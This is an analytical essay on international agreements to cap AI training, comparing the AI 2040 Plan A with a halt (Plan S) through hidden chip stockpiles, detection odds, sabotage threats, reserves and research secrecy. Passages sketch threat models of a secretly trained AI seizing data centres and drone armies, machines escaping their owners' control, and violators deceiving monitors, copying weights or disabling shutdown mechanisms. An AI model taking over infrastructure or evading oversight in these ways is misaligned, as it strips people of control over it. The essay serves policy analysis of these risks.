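A slow project can still overtake a rival that has stopped. AI 2040 lets legal AI keep improving for years before the pause, so a secret project has to catch up with systems that are still getting better. Under a cap with an effective research ban, the honest side makes no progress, so a project that needs 14 years to do a year's work will be a year ahead after 14 years. A deep cap with a research ban therefore helps a cheater only if the agreement lasts a long time and the project stays hidden.

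### From a better model to usable power

Even if a hidden project produced the best AI in the world, its owner could dominate a rival only by putting that AI to use. One commenter on AI 2040 distinguished two cases. If the AI could somehow produce an invincible army in a basement, without any industry, the other side would have no warning. If it had to build robots that build better robots, then more chips and drones, others would probably notice the factories and bomb them.

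Neither cyberattacks nor weapons research requires factories. But an attack that switches off a rival's power grid reveals to the rival that someone has a new capability, and its engineers can start repairing the weaknesses it exploited. A country that wants to keep its cheating secret has to use the AI for things that look ordinary, such as somewhat better intelligence or unusually profitable trading, which are useful but don't disarm anyone. A decisive attack would have to do nearly everything at once, with tools that the country had never tried on the real target. Bunn and Tsipis described a similar problem for missiles, which is that no country can rehearse an attack on hundreds of silos.

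The depth of the limits affects this step in two opposite ways. Several people in the AI 2040 discussion preferred a stricter plan that would destroy many existing chips and the machines that make new ones. One of AI 2040's creators replied that a secret project with 100,000 chips might gain little strategic advantage in a world full of legal AI, but could gain a real one in a world that had given up AI. In this example, by 2040 the project might have made its training methods 10 to 100 times as efficient and be a few years from automating AI research.

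The commenter who worried least about secret projects countered that a secretly trained AI could try to take over huge data centres, widespread robots and drone armies if they already existed, but would otherwise have to start building from nothing, in plain view. A deep limit on AI therefore makes having a better AI a bigger advantage, but leaves that AI fewer machines to take over. AI 2040's creator thought it wasn't obvious which effect is larger, even with a model of both AI progress and secret sites.

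### How long the secret would have to last

A slower project must stay hidden for longer. The table gives the chance that a project is still undiscovered after one, three and ten years, if the monthly chance of discovery stays the same.

| Monthly chance of discovery | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 70% | 30% |
| 5% | 54% | 16% | 0.2% |

The commenter quoted above put the chance that spies would uncover a secret project at over 70% in a world that had dismantled its chip industry. A 1% chance of discovery each month adds up to about that much over ten years, but at the same rate a one-year project would have an 89% chance of staying secret. The estimate is therefore reassuring only if secret projects are slow.

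A trained model is also harder to eliminate after discovery than a missile. Inspectors can watch a missile go into a crusher and know there is one fewer. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte drive, and nobody can prove that they have destroyed the last copy. The researchers also remember what they learned. A government that confesses and hands over its secret cluster may still be able to resume where it stopped.

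Copies of the model need chips to run, though, and a large research effort needs a lot of them. If the other parties find and seize the hidden cluster, the cheat keeps the model but loses most of its ability to use it, unless the cheat can secretly run copies on legal chips.

### What could play the part of submarines

An honest party to an AI agreement could respond to a secret lead in several ways, but none is as dependable as missile submarines are against a few hidden missiles.

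The honest side could resume training openly, which is a powerful response if it has kept its chips. By AI 2040's numbers, 100 million open chips do as much computing in 18 days as 500,000 secret ones do in ten years. Hardware would therefore not hold the honest side back, though it couldn't really repeat ten years of research in 18 days, since many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. If the agreement had destroyed the legal chips, the secret cluster might be the largest in the world, and nobody could respond quickly.

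But legal chips are more like missiles in silos than missiles on submarines, because they sit in a limited number of large buildings and registering them under an agreement tells everyone where they are. A cheat whose AI was very good at breaking into computers might disable them before revealing anything else. If leaders believe that superintelligence could kill everyone, a threat to resume the race in response to cheating is also hard to believe, because they would be doing what the agreement was supposed to prevent. This is somewhat like Payne's objection to threats against cities. One reader of AI 2040 also feared that, because the plan makes research public, a collapse of the agreement would leave dozens of developers able to build superintelligence instead of a few.

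Sabotage is the most discussed answer. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang describe mutual assured AI malfunction. They expect major powers to restrain each other by threatening to disable, for example with cyberattacks, any AI project that looks likely to give its owner a monopoly on power. They deny that this is a call to attack other countries' AI facilities and compare it to nuclear deterrence, in which the threat is supposed to make the attack unnecessary. AI 2040 relies on a similar threat against computing power.

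*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also treats deterrence as a promising strategy, but argues that sabotage is unlikely to do more than slow AI progress and might escalate into war. If developers learned to protect their projects against hackers and saboteurs, the only deterrent left would be the threat of missile strikes, which the paper considers dangerously unstable.

A hidden project is also harder to sabotage, because saboteurs have to know where their target is. Threats of sabotage work best against the enormous, visible data centres that countries would use to race without an agreement. A party cheating on an agreement would use small or disguised sites, possibly with no internet connection. Even if inspectors found them, the cheating party might already have sent copies of the model elsewhere. Sabotage could then no longer eliminate the model, and the other parties would have to rely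 on punishment, such as sanctions or war.

Existing nuclear forces might also keep a lead from being decisive. A country with missile submarines can still devastate a rival that has a far better model. To prevent this, the cheat would have to find the submarines, stop them from receiving or obeying orders, or shoot down their warheads. Finding submarines and shooting down warheads would take new sensors and interceptors as well as software, and other countries would probably see this hardware being deployed. Interfering with orders is the most worrying of the three because it might be possible by cyberattack alone. But an attacker could not be sure that the cyberattack had worked until it was too late to call off the attack.

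Nuclear weapons protect mainly against conquest. A government could credibly threaten to use them if its rival invaded, but the threat would be much less credible if the rival trained an illegal model, came to dominate a few industries or became much richer. A rival that avoided obvious provocation might therefore extend its lead until the nuclear threat no longer worked. Nuclear weapons also cannot deter a machine that has escaped its owner's control, because it may have no cities to lose. Very deep nuclear cuts would weaken the protection against conquest, since a better AI would have to track only a few submarines. Governments that wanted 100 warheads on each side and a low cap on AI training would have to consider the two limits together.

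For these reasons, a modest secret lead is unlikely to let one nuclear power defeat another outright. A country without nuclear weapons, or without a large stock of chips, has much less protection. It would depend on an ally's promise to defend it, and American allies already have doubts about such promises.

### Would a frightened government cheat?

Some people think the problem is exaggerated because governments would sign a strict AI agreement only if they were afraid of AI. In the AI 2040 discussion, the commenter who expected spies to find secret projects also argued that neither the United States nor China would want to start one. They would be afraid of the technology themselves and would know that the other side was afraid enough to bomb them.

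Another commenter replied that the game theory doesn't work out this way, because each country can always gain power over the other by going further than would be best for both. If they think AI is very dangerous, they will agree on a lower cap, but each will still want to exceed it. The first commenter answered that countries sometimes keep their word even when it isn't in their narrow interest.

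A simple model shows what each side of this dispute gets right. Let x be how far a country develops AI. Each unit of x benefits both countries by 10 and gives the country that develops it another 10 at the other's expense. The danger harms each country by F × x²/2, where F measures how dangerous AI is. The natural cap is 10/F, the level of x that is best for the two countries together. A country that cheats would prefer 20/F, because it also counts what it gains at its rival's expense. The table below gives the cheat's gain from secretly going to that level, if its own view of the danger is the one in the second column.

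| F when the parties set the cap | F in the cheat's opinion | Cap | Cheat's preferred level | Gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 180 |

Some temptation to cheat always remains, since even a frightened country would like to go to twice the cap. But when AI is ten times as dangerous, the gain from cheating is only a tenth as large. If the risk of getting caught carries an expected loss of 20, a country gains overall by cheating in the first row but not in the second. It would go to twice the cap in both rows, so this is another case in which the ratio is a poor measure of the temptation.

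The last row is the worrying one. The parties agreed on a low cap because they were afraid, but one of them has since lost that fear, perhaps after an election or because its scientists thought they had solved the problem of controlling AI. It now has more than three times as much to gain from cheating as it would under the looser cap of 10. A deep cap therefore seems safest while everyone who might break it believes in the danger, but it becomes most tempting to break if one government changes its mind. The model assumes that danger rises smoothly. If danger instead jumped at a known threshold, a cheat would stop just short of it, but nobody knows where such a threshold would be.

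### Attacking on suspicion

A government can have reason to take drastic action before it finds a secret project. Suppose it thinks a decisive lead for its rival would be 20 times as bad as attacking now, and that an attack would certainly stop the project. Attacking is then the better choice if it thinks the chance of such a lead is above 5%.

That chance depends on both the suspicion and the four steps. If a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival has a secret project, and gives each step a 50% chance, the danger is only about 0.6%. If it gives each step an 80% chance, the danger is about 4%, just below the threshold. But a government convinced that any secret project must end in domination sees the full 10%, and attacks. If inspectors with a 40% chance of detecting a project found nothing, the government might not change its mind, since its suspicion would only fall to about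 6%.

People who call any hidden run decisive may want to build support for inspection, but they also make war seem justified on less suspicion. The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a warning, because a misreading of Iraq's obstruction helped lead to it. An AI project would be harder to rule out than a chemical weapons plant, and officials who expected runaway progress might think they had only weeks to decide.

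The main restraint on such an attack is that a government that only suspects a project usually doesn't know where it is. If it has a 50% chance of hitting the right site, the threshold in the example rises from 5% to 10%. It could improve its chances by attacking every large data centre and power station in the country, but that would start a major war, probably against a nuclear power. The suspected country can anticipate this too, and may scatter or hide its legal chips to protect them, which would look like preparation for cheating.

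Daley points out that how decisive countries expect a lead to be also affects whether they agree to monitoring. If both sides expect a small lead to be temporary, each gains from early warning of what the other is doing. If they expect a large lead to become permanent, the country ahead has little reason to accept monitoring, because warning would only help its rival catch up. Nuclear agreements could rely on a rough balance in which each side was vulnerable to the other, and Daley doubts that a race for a lasting monopoly would offer anything similar.

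A defender of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's plan discusses testing what a secret project could do by letting international authorities run a closely supervised "shadow" project, with only as many chips as they think a cheat could hide. If it got nowhere in five years, governments would have less reason to panic about a few thousand missing chips. But if it succeeded, the authorities would have built the thing they were trying to prevent. The defender was undecided, sometimes seeing the idea as ordinary security testing and sometimes as risking disaster in pursuit of an imaginary threat.

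## Looser caps, phased cuts and other ways to make small violations harmless

Letting everyone keep many legal chips makes a few thousand missing ones less alarming. Plan A, the agreement that the AI 2040 scenario recommends, includes this approach. The United States and China find nearly all existing chips, move them into data centres that each side can audit, and then let the total grow while restricting how owners use the chips. Astral Codex Ten explains that a ceiling on AI capabilities rises at the same rate for both countries until the mid-2030s, then stays at about the level of the best human experts until researchers are confident that they can align something smarter.

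Most of the progress under Plan A comes from extra chips instead of better methods, because inspectors can guard chips more easily than methods. Extra computing power also lets developers choose less efficient but safer designs, such as models that write out their reasoning in readable words.

The main alternative is Plan S, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* defines as a halt to all frontier progress for at least a few years. One commenter on *AI 2040* wanted to go further and destroy much of the existing stock of chips, chip factories and chipmaking machines, and disperse the companies' expert teams. If such an agreement collapsed, the commenter expected countries to need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train leading models again, which would leave time to revive the agreement.

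One of AI 2040's creators thought this might be at least as good as Plan A, apart from the worry that 100,000 hidden chips would be worth more in a world that had given up AI.

In AI 2040's storyline, the secret project has 500,000 chips, or 0.25% of the legal stock of 200 million. But if a halt left only 100,000 legal chips, a cheat with 100,000 hidden ones would have as many as everyone else combined. Cutting the legal stock would also slow an open race if the agreement failed, and the next table includes this effect. It uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that with a tenth of the computing power, AI would take about six times as long (80% range 3.5 to 8) to improve itself to superintelligence.

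| Legal chips | 100,000 hidden chips as a share | 1 million hidden chips as a share | How much slower an open race would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 0.05% | 0.5% | no change |
| 20 million | 0.5% | 5% | 3.5 to 8 times |
| 2 million | 5% | 50% | 12 to 64 times |
| 100,000 | 100% | 1,000% | 60 to 960 times |

The last row stretches the estimate much too far to be a forecast. But the second row suggests that a moderate cut might be better than either extreme, since it makes an open race several times slower and still leaves a cheater with a million chips far behind. The AI Futures Project lists this kind of agreement, which would limit each country's stock of chips or the number it adds, among the plans it would like someone to work out in detail.

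Destroying legal chips under a treaty leaves the hidden ones intact. AI 2040's median estimate is that China could divert about a million chips from a stock of 200 million. If the parties then destroyed 99% of the legal chips, the hidden chips would go from 0.5% of the legal stock to 50%. The hidden chips would wear out over time, but so would the legal ones, so that percentage might not fall.

### Why legal chips are not like legal missiles

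The argument for Plan A is closely related to Schelling's case for higher missile limits. In both, a larger legal stock makes a hidden stock of a given size less able to upset the balance. But chips protect their owner only if they are put to useful work, while missiles do so just by surviving an attack.

Under Plan A, many of the legal chips serve customers, and the capability ceiling forbids some of the research a cheat would do. Suppose monitors allow only 1% of the 200 million legal chips to work on more capable models. The cheat's 500,000 chips would equal a quarter of the chips legally doing that work, though only 0.25% of all legal chips. Once the ceiling stops rising, no one may legally work on exceeding it, so the cheat has no legal competition.

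The other 99% of chips can still help. They can run AI that finds and repairs the weaknesses a cheat might attack, or they can switch to training when someone discovers the violation. Switching helps only if the discovery comes before the cheat can do something decisive, no matter how many legal chips are available.

Extra legal chips can also add only so much protection. According to AI 2040, a project with 0.25% of the world's chips is already very slow. Making the legal stock another hundred times larger would cut that share to 0.0025% but remove only whatever small danger was left.

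### Dry tinder

Large legal stocks make open breakout more dangerous. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares Plan A to a city that halts a fire outside its gates and then builds huge structures out of dry wood to study it. Computing power in the scenario grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes runaway AI improvement five times as fast, the process would run 25 times as fast in 2033 and about 600 times as fast in 2040. What would have taken a year without the agreement would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

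The 14 hours is probably too short, because some experiments take a fixed time however many chips there are. With the AI Futures Project's low estimate of a 3.5-fold speedup for each tenfold increase, the year would shrink to about a month in 2033 and two and a half days in 2040. Even that would give governments very little time to respond.

Better algorithms also accumulate. Under Plan A, companies publish their new algorithms, and regulators ban the ones they consider too dangerous to use. A country that quits the agreement can apply all the banned ones at once. The number of companies and countries with enough chips to try this grows during the 2030s.

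The legal stock also lets a government cheat without hidden chips, by secretly misusing its monitored data centres. It would have to deceive the monitors only for as long as the job took. Monitors with a 50% chance of noticing each day would almost certainly catch a two-week violation, but would have only about a one-in-three chance of catching a 14-hour one. Making hidden chips harmless in this way therefore makes monitoring the legal ones much more important.

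*Plan A by AI 2040*, a commentary on the scenario, questions whether the speed of such an explosion is a major cause of risk, and suggests that the danger will depend on how much people know about aligning AI. If Plan A produced several good years of safety research before it collapsed, a faster race might still be safer than the slower one it replaced. Davidson accepts that this depends on how dangerous AI would have been anyway. Making a race faster hardly matters if it was already 99% likely to kill everyone, but the extra chips could make things much worse if the risk was 10% because a chip shortage would have prevented a runaway.

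Davidson leans towards reversing the plan, at least at first. Governments would ban new chips and factories, and let AI improve slowly through better methods. This is easier to undo, because a government that changes its mind can build data centres later, whereas persuading people to destroy valuable ones is very hard. But it also helps secret projects, because methods, unlike chips, leak. Davidson suggests favouring methods that work only on very large clusters, and tailoring them to legal hardware so that they run badly on a cheat's chips. Nobody knows yet how well either would work.

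### Which failure is more likely

Each tenfold increase in the legal stock makes a hidden stock of a given size a tenth as large relative to it, but makes an open race about five times as fast. Whether the increase is worthwhile depends on how likely hidden cheating and an open race each are.

One of AI 2040's authors cites a co-author's estimate of about a 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or degrade significantly in its first ten years. The citing author estimates about a 20% chance that under Plan A a secret project would overtake the agreement or come close enough to force the parties' hand, and thinks a breakdown would turn out slightly better than that, by a factor of about 1.3. Even after adjusting for this difference, breakdown is roughly twice as large a danger as secret projects.

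These are personal judgements. In a comment, a member of the team put the risk of breakdown or serious impairment at 35% to 40% within five years, which at a steady rate would be about 60% within ten. This is close to the 50% estimate, but both come with a reference to the same supplement, so they probably aren't independent. Past agreements have varied greatly in how long they lasted. Astral Codex Ten notes that the American and Russian agreements on strategic weapons lasted for decades, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

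If breakdown is the larger danger, adding chips to guard against secret projects may increase the overall risk. But neither estimate settles the choice between Plan A and Plan S, because an agreement's chance of survival depends on its design. The team member who gave the five-year figure guesses that Plan S would be more likely to fail, because better AI could supply technology that helps stabilize an agreement. A halt also has to last longer. At the rate implied by the 50% estimate, an agreement would have a one-in-four chance of surviving 20 years and a one-in-eight chance of surviving 30.

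Dismantling the chip industry would change what happens after a failure more than it would change the chance of one. If the commenter is right that rebuilding takes 10 to 20 years, a collapse in the tenth year would be much less urgent than one under Plan A. But chip companies and their investors would take an enormous loss at the start. The commenter guessed that the announcement of Plan A would also cause a stock-market crash, 30% to 50% as large as the one from dismantling.

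### The case for a low cap anyway

Making small violations harmless achieves little if the legal activity is itself disastrous. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, a cheater who trains on 10,000 hidden chips for a year gains nothing, but only because licensed developers may openly do larger training runs.

Scher and colleagues favour a low cap mainly for this reason. They add that it is hard to recover from stopping too late. Once someone has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe if anyone runs it, governments have to control running models as well as training them, which requires more invasive measures. A model that can do AI research could also discover methods that make up for a shortage of chips.

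A made-up example shows how the risk from legal development can outweigh the risk from cheating. Suppose a loose cap lets 20 developers train powerful models, and each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 18%. Now suppose a low cap stops all 20, but there is a 20% chance that somebody starts a secret project and a 10% chance that such a project ends in catastrophe. The total risk is then 2%, even though the low cap makes cheating more tempting. But if each legal developer's risk is only 0.05%, the loose cap is safer, with a total risk of about 1%.

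The dispute over the two plans is largely about that number. The AI Futures Project expects monitors to keep legal AI under control up to the level of top human experts, and wants to use it for safety research while the agreement lasts. The author who estimated the risk from secret projects puts the chance of a great future at 95% if the parties carry out Plan A well for ten years, 50% if they impose harsh and undiscriminating compute caps for the same period, and 20% with no slowdown. But if half of all agreements collapsed and left the world no better off than with no agreement, the first two figures would fall to about 58% and 35%. The gap between them also depends on Plan A being carried out well, which requires regulators to make a series of difficult judgements about what is safe. The team member who gave the five-year figure concedes that a misjudgement leading to disaster is more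 likely under Plan A than under the simpler halt.

Scher and colleagues accept a greater temptation to cheat because they think what a looser cap allows is worse. That is reasonable for someone who mainly fears an uncontrollable AI, but a reader more worried about domination by a rival has much more reason to want a large legal stock.

### Cutting in phases

The parties can lower the limit in phases. Wiesner's essay in Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960) sets out four. Negotiators first agree on force sizes, inspections and a timetable. The countries then cut down to a deterrent of perhaps 100 to 400 large nuclear weapons, which might take as little as three years. After that, they reduce the deterrent further as inspectors gain experience, and build up an international security force. They give up their remaining weapons only when they have enough confidence in that force.

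The early cuts stay safe because the remaining missiles make up for any that inspectors might have missed. In the earlier example, the parties could stop at 440 missiles each while a cheat might be hiding 500, and go down to 232 once inspectors could rule out more than 50 hidden missiles. Wiesner also thought that agreeing on the final level in advance would make each step easier to negotiate, since a country can accept a slightly unfavourable step it knows is temporary.

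Inspection would expand in phases too, using an idea from Louis Sohn, a Harvard professor of international law. Inspectors would search only part of each country at first, choosing the area unpredictably, and add more as disarmament went on. This eased the Soviet fear of exposing everything while the United States was still heavily armed. If a country has hidden missiles in five of its ten zones, inspectors who open three zones at random and search them thoroughly have a 92% chance of finding some. If all the hidden missiles are in one zone, the chance is only 30%. Inspectors also have to keep watching the zones they have searched, or the country can move its missiles into them.

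Phasing therefore deals with uncertainty about inspection, which is one of the main obstacles to a deep limit. But it takes time, which matters more for AI than it did for missiles. Suppose governments lower a cap from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP over three years while training methods become three times as efficient each year. By the end, methods are 27 times as efficient, so the largest legal run produces a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the start, almost three times the original cap. A long timetable also gives a cheat more time to hide chips before inspectors arrive.

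Scher and colleagues nevertheless propose a staged version of their agreement, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures, because governments are not yet willing to accept the full agreement. It is probably best to count chips before limiting training. A register of chips takes time to compile and becomes harder to complete as the stock grows, whereas governments can lower a cap whenever they agree to.

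### Reserves

Wiesner also addressed countries' fear that the agreement would collapse after they had disarmed. In the early stages, they could put surplus weapons into internationally supervised depots instead of destroying them. If the other parties failed to carry out later steps, these countries would get their weapons back. Once everybody trusted the agreement, the owners would destroy the stored weapons.

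AI 2040 includes a similar measure, in which each country keeps some chips in "cold storage" to use if the agreement fails. According to Davidson, these reserves match the balance before the agreement, with 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for everyone else.

A reserve makes a small hidden stock less valuable if the reserve is large enough and its owner can start it quickly, which requires having buildings and electricity ready. A reserve of a million chips would need six months to repeat the computing that 100,000 hidden chips do in five years, and a reserve of 10 million would need 18 days. But the owner could also use every chip in the reserve in an open race, so a reserve reduces the danger from covert cheating but makes breakout easier.

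Unequal reserves protect the side with more chips well against cheating, but hardly protect the other side at all. Suppose the whole world keeps 10 million chips in reserve, of which the United States has 8 million and China 800,000. If China hides another 500,000, its stock grows by more than 60% but is still only about a sixth the size of the United States' stock. If the United States hides 500,000, it adds just 6% to a stock that was already ten times China's.

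### Agreeing to destroy data centres

Plan A relies on mutually assured compute destruction to deal with the chips built during the agreement. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the aim as making progress reversible. The United States puts its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China puts its own in Canada. The chips stop working unless the rival keeps sending encrypted permission. If the deal breaks down, each country can destroy the other's data centres, or its own before the rival can seize them.

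The idea is much like the threats of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe, except that the parties agree in advance where the targets are and make them easy to destroy. This removes one of the biggest problems with sabotage, but only for legal data centres, and it doesn't help against a cluster that nobody has found.

Davidson doubts that the threat would work even against legal sites. Monitors might take days to detect a violation, and the violator could copy its models elsewhere in the meantime. It might also have disabled the shutdown mechanism or prepared troops to defend the sites. A third power adds another difficulty, because if only China could reach some of Europe's data centres, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

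Davidson's greatest concern is whether a government would choose to carry out the threat. The fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks would here deter enforcement, because a country that destroys its rival's data centres expects to lose its own. China's computing power would also fall from about half of America's to a tenth. To prevent rapid rebuilding, both sides would have to destroy chip factories and robots too, which by then might be most of the physical economy. If a government considers that loss a fifth as bad as human extinction, destruction makes sense only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 20 percentage points. A president less afraid of AI than the one who signed the agreement might well decide to race instead.

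One possible fix is to have highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm would be catastrophic. If 1,000 sites each have a one-in-a-million daily chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 31%.

Another argument for keeping the legal stock of chips moderate is that destruction works better when there are fewer chips to destroy. Governments would find it easier to give up 20 million chips than the basis of their whole economy.

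### Limits on research

Neither reserves nor destruction stops a hidden cluster from becoming more powerful as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. If inspectors had found 86% of a cheat's 72,000 hidden chips, a discovery of that size could let the remaining 10,000 or so do the work of all 72,000.

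Limiting research addresses this directly, but governments disagree about secrecy, with good reason, because publishing research lets outsiders check whether companies are behaving safely but also gives new methods to secret projects. The paper that estimated the risk from secret projects compared three approaches.

| Approach | Share of AI progress a secret project could use | Share of safety-relevant information that reaches the public |
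|---|---|---|
| Publish training code and algorithms | 38% | 90% |
| Let isolated auditors publish redacted reports | 24% | 40% |
| Keep researchers and auditors almost completely isolated | 7% | 0% |

These are guesses too, and they assume that half of progress comes from methods and data and half from computing power. If methods accounted for more, openness would help cheaters more.

In the discussion of AI Futures Project's scenario, a supporter of secrecy proposed requiring security clearances for researchers and permanently stationing Chinese officials in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. Another commenter pointed out that if those laboratories discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence, the only governments that knew would be the two best able to use it in secret. Such secrecy protects against small groups but makes the two main parties more dangerous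 to each other.

Enforcement is also harder than it is for chips. A commenter who preferred dismantling the industry imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a new training dataset. Academics suspect that the company's model has become smarter in ways the tests don't show, but by the time an overworked American regulator raises the matter, companies in several countries have copied the method. The commenter doubted that such regulation could slow progress more than twofold, and trusted governments much more to control physical objects. Even a twofold slowdown would help by giving inspectors more time to find hidden chips, but it wouldn't make a low cap safe by itself.

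### Finding out what a cheat could do

The "shadow" project mentioned earlier would use only as many chips as a cheat could hide, to test how far a secret project could get. After ten years without legal frontier research, governments would have little idea what 100,000 chips could achieve, and the shadow project is the only one of these remedies that would help with that problem.

How much a shadow team's failure would reassure governments depends on how good the team was. Suppose governments start with a 30% belief that a cheat could succeed with the number of chips the team was given. If the team would succeed 80% of the time when success was possible, its failure should reduce that belief to about 8%. If safety rules made the team so cautious that it would succeed only 40% of the time, the belief should fall only to about 20%. The authorities also have to guess how many chips a cheat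 would have. A failure with 10,000 chips is weak evidence about a cheat with 100,000, and estimates of how many could escape control range from 10,000 to 500,000.

The defender of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's plan who discussed the idea noted that success would create a danger and, more fundamentally, that if international authorities could safely supervise the development of superintelligence, the world probably wouldn't need an agreement to prevent it.

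The authorities could reduce the risk by stopping the project at an agreed point well below the dangerous level. They would then learn how quickly a small team improves its methods, which is one of the most uncertain numbers in the argument, but they would have to extrapolate from there to the dangerous level, which is the part that matters most.
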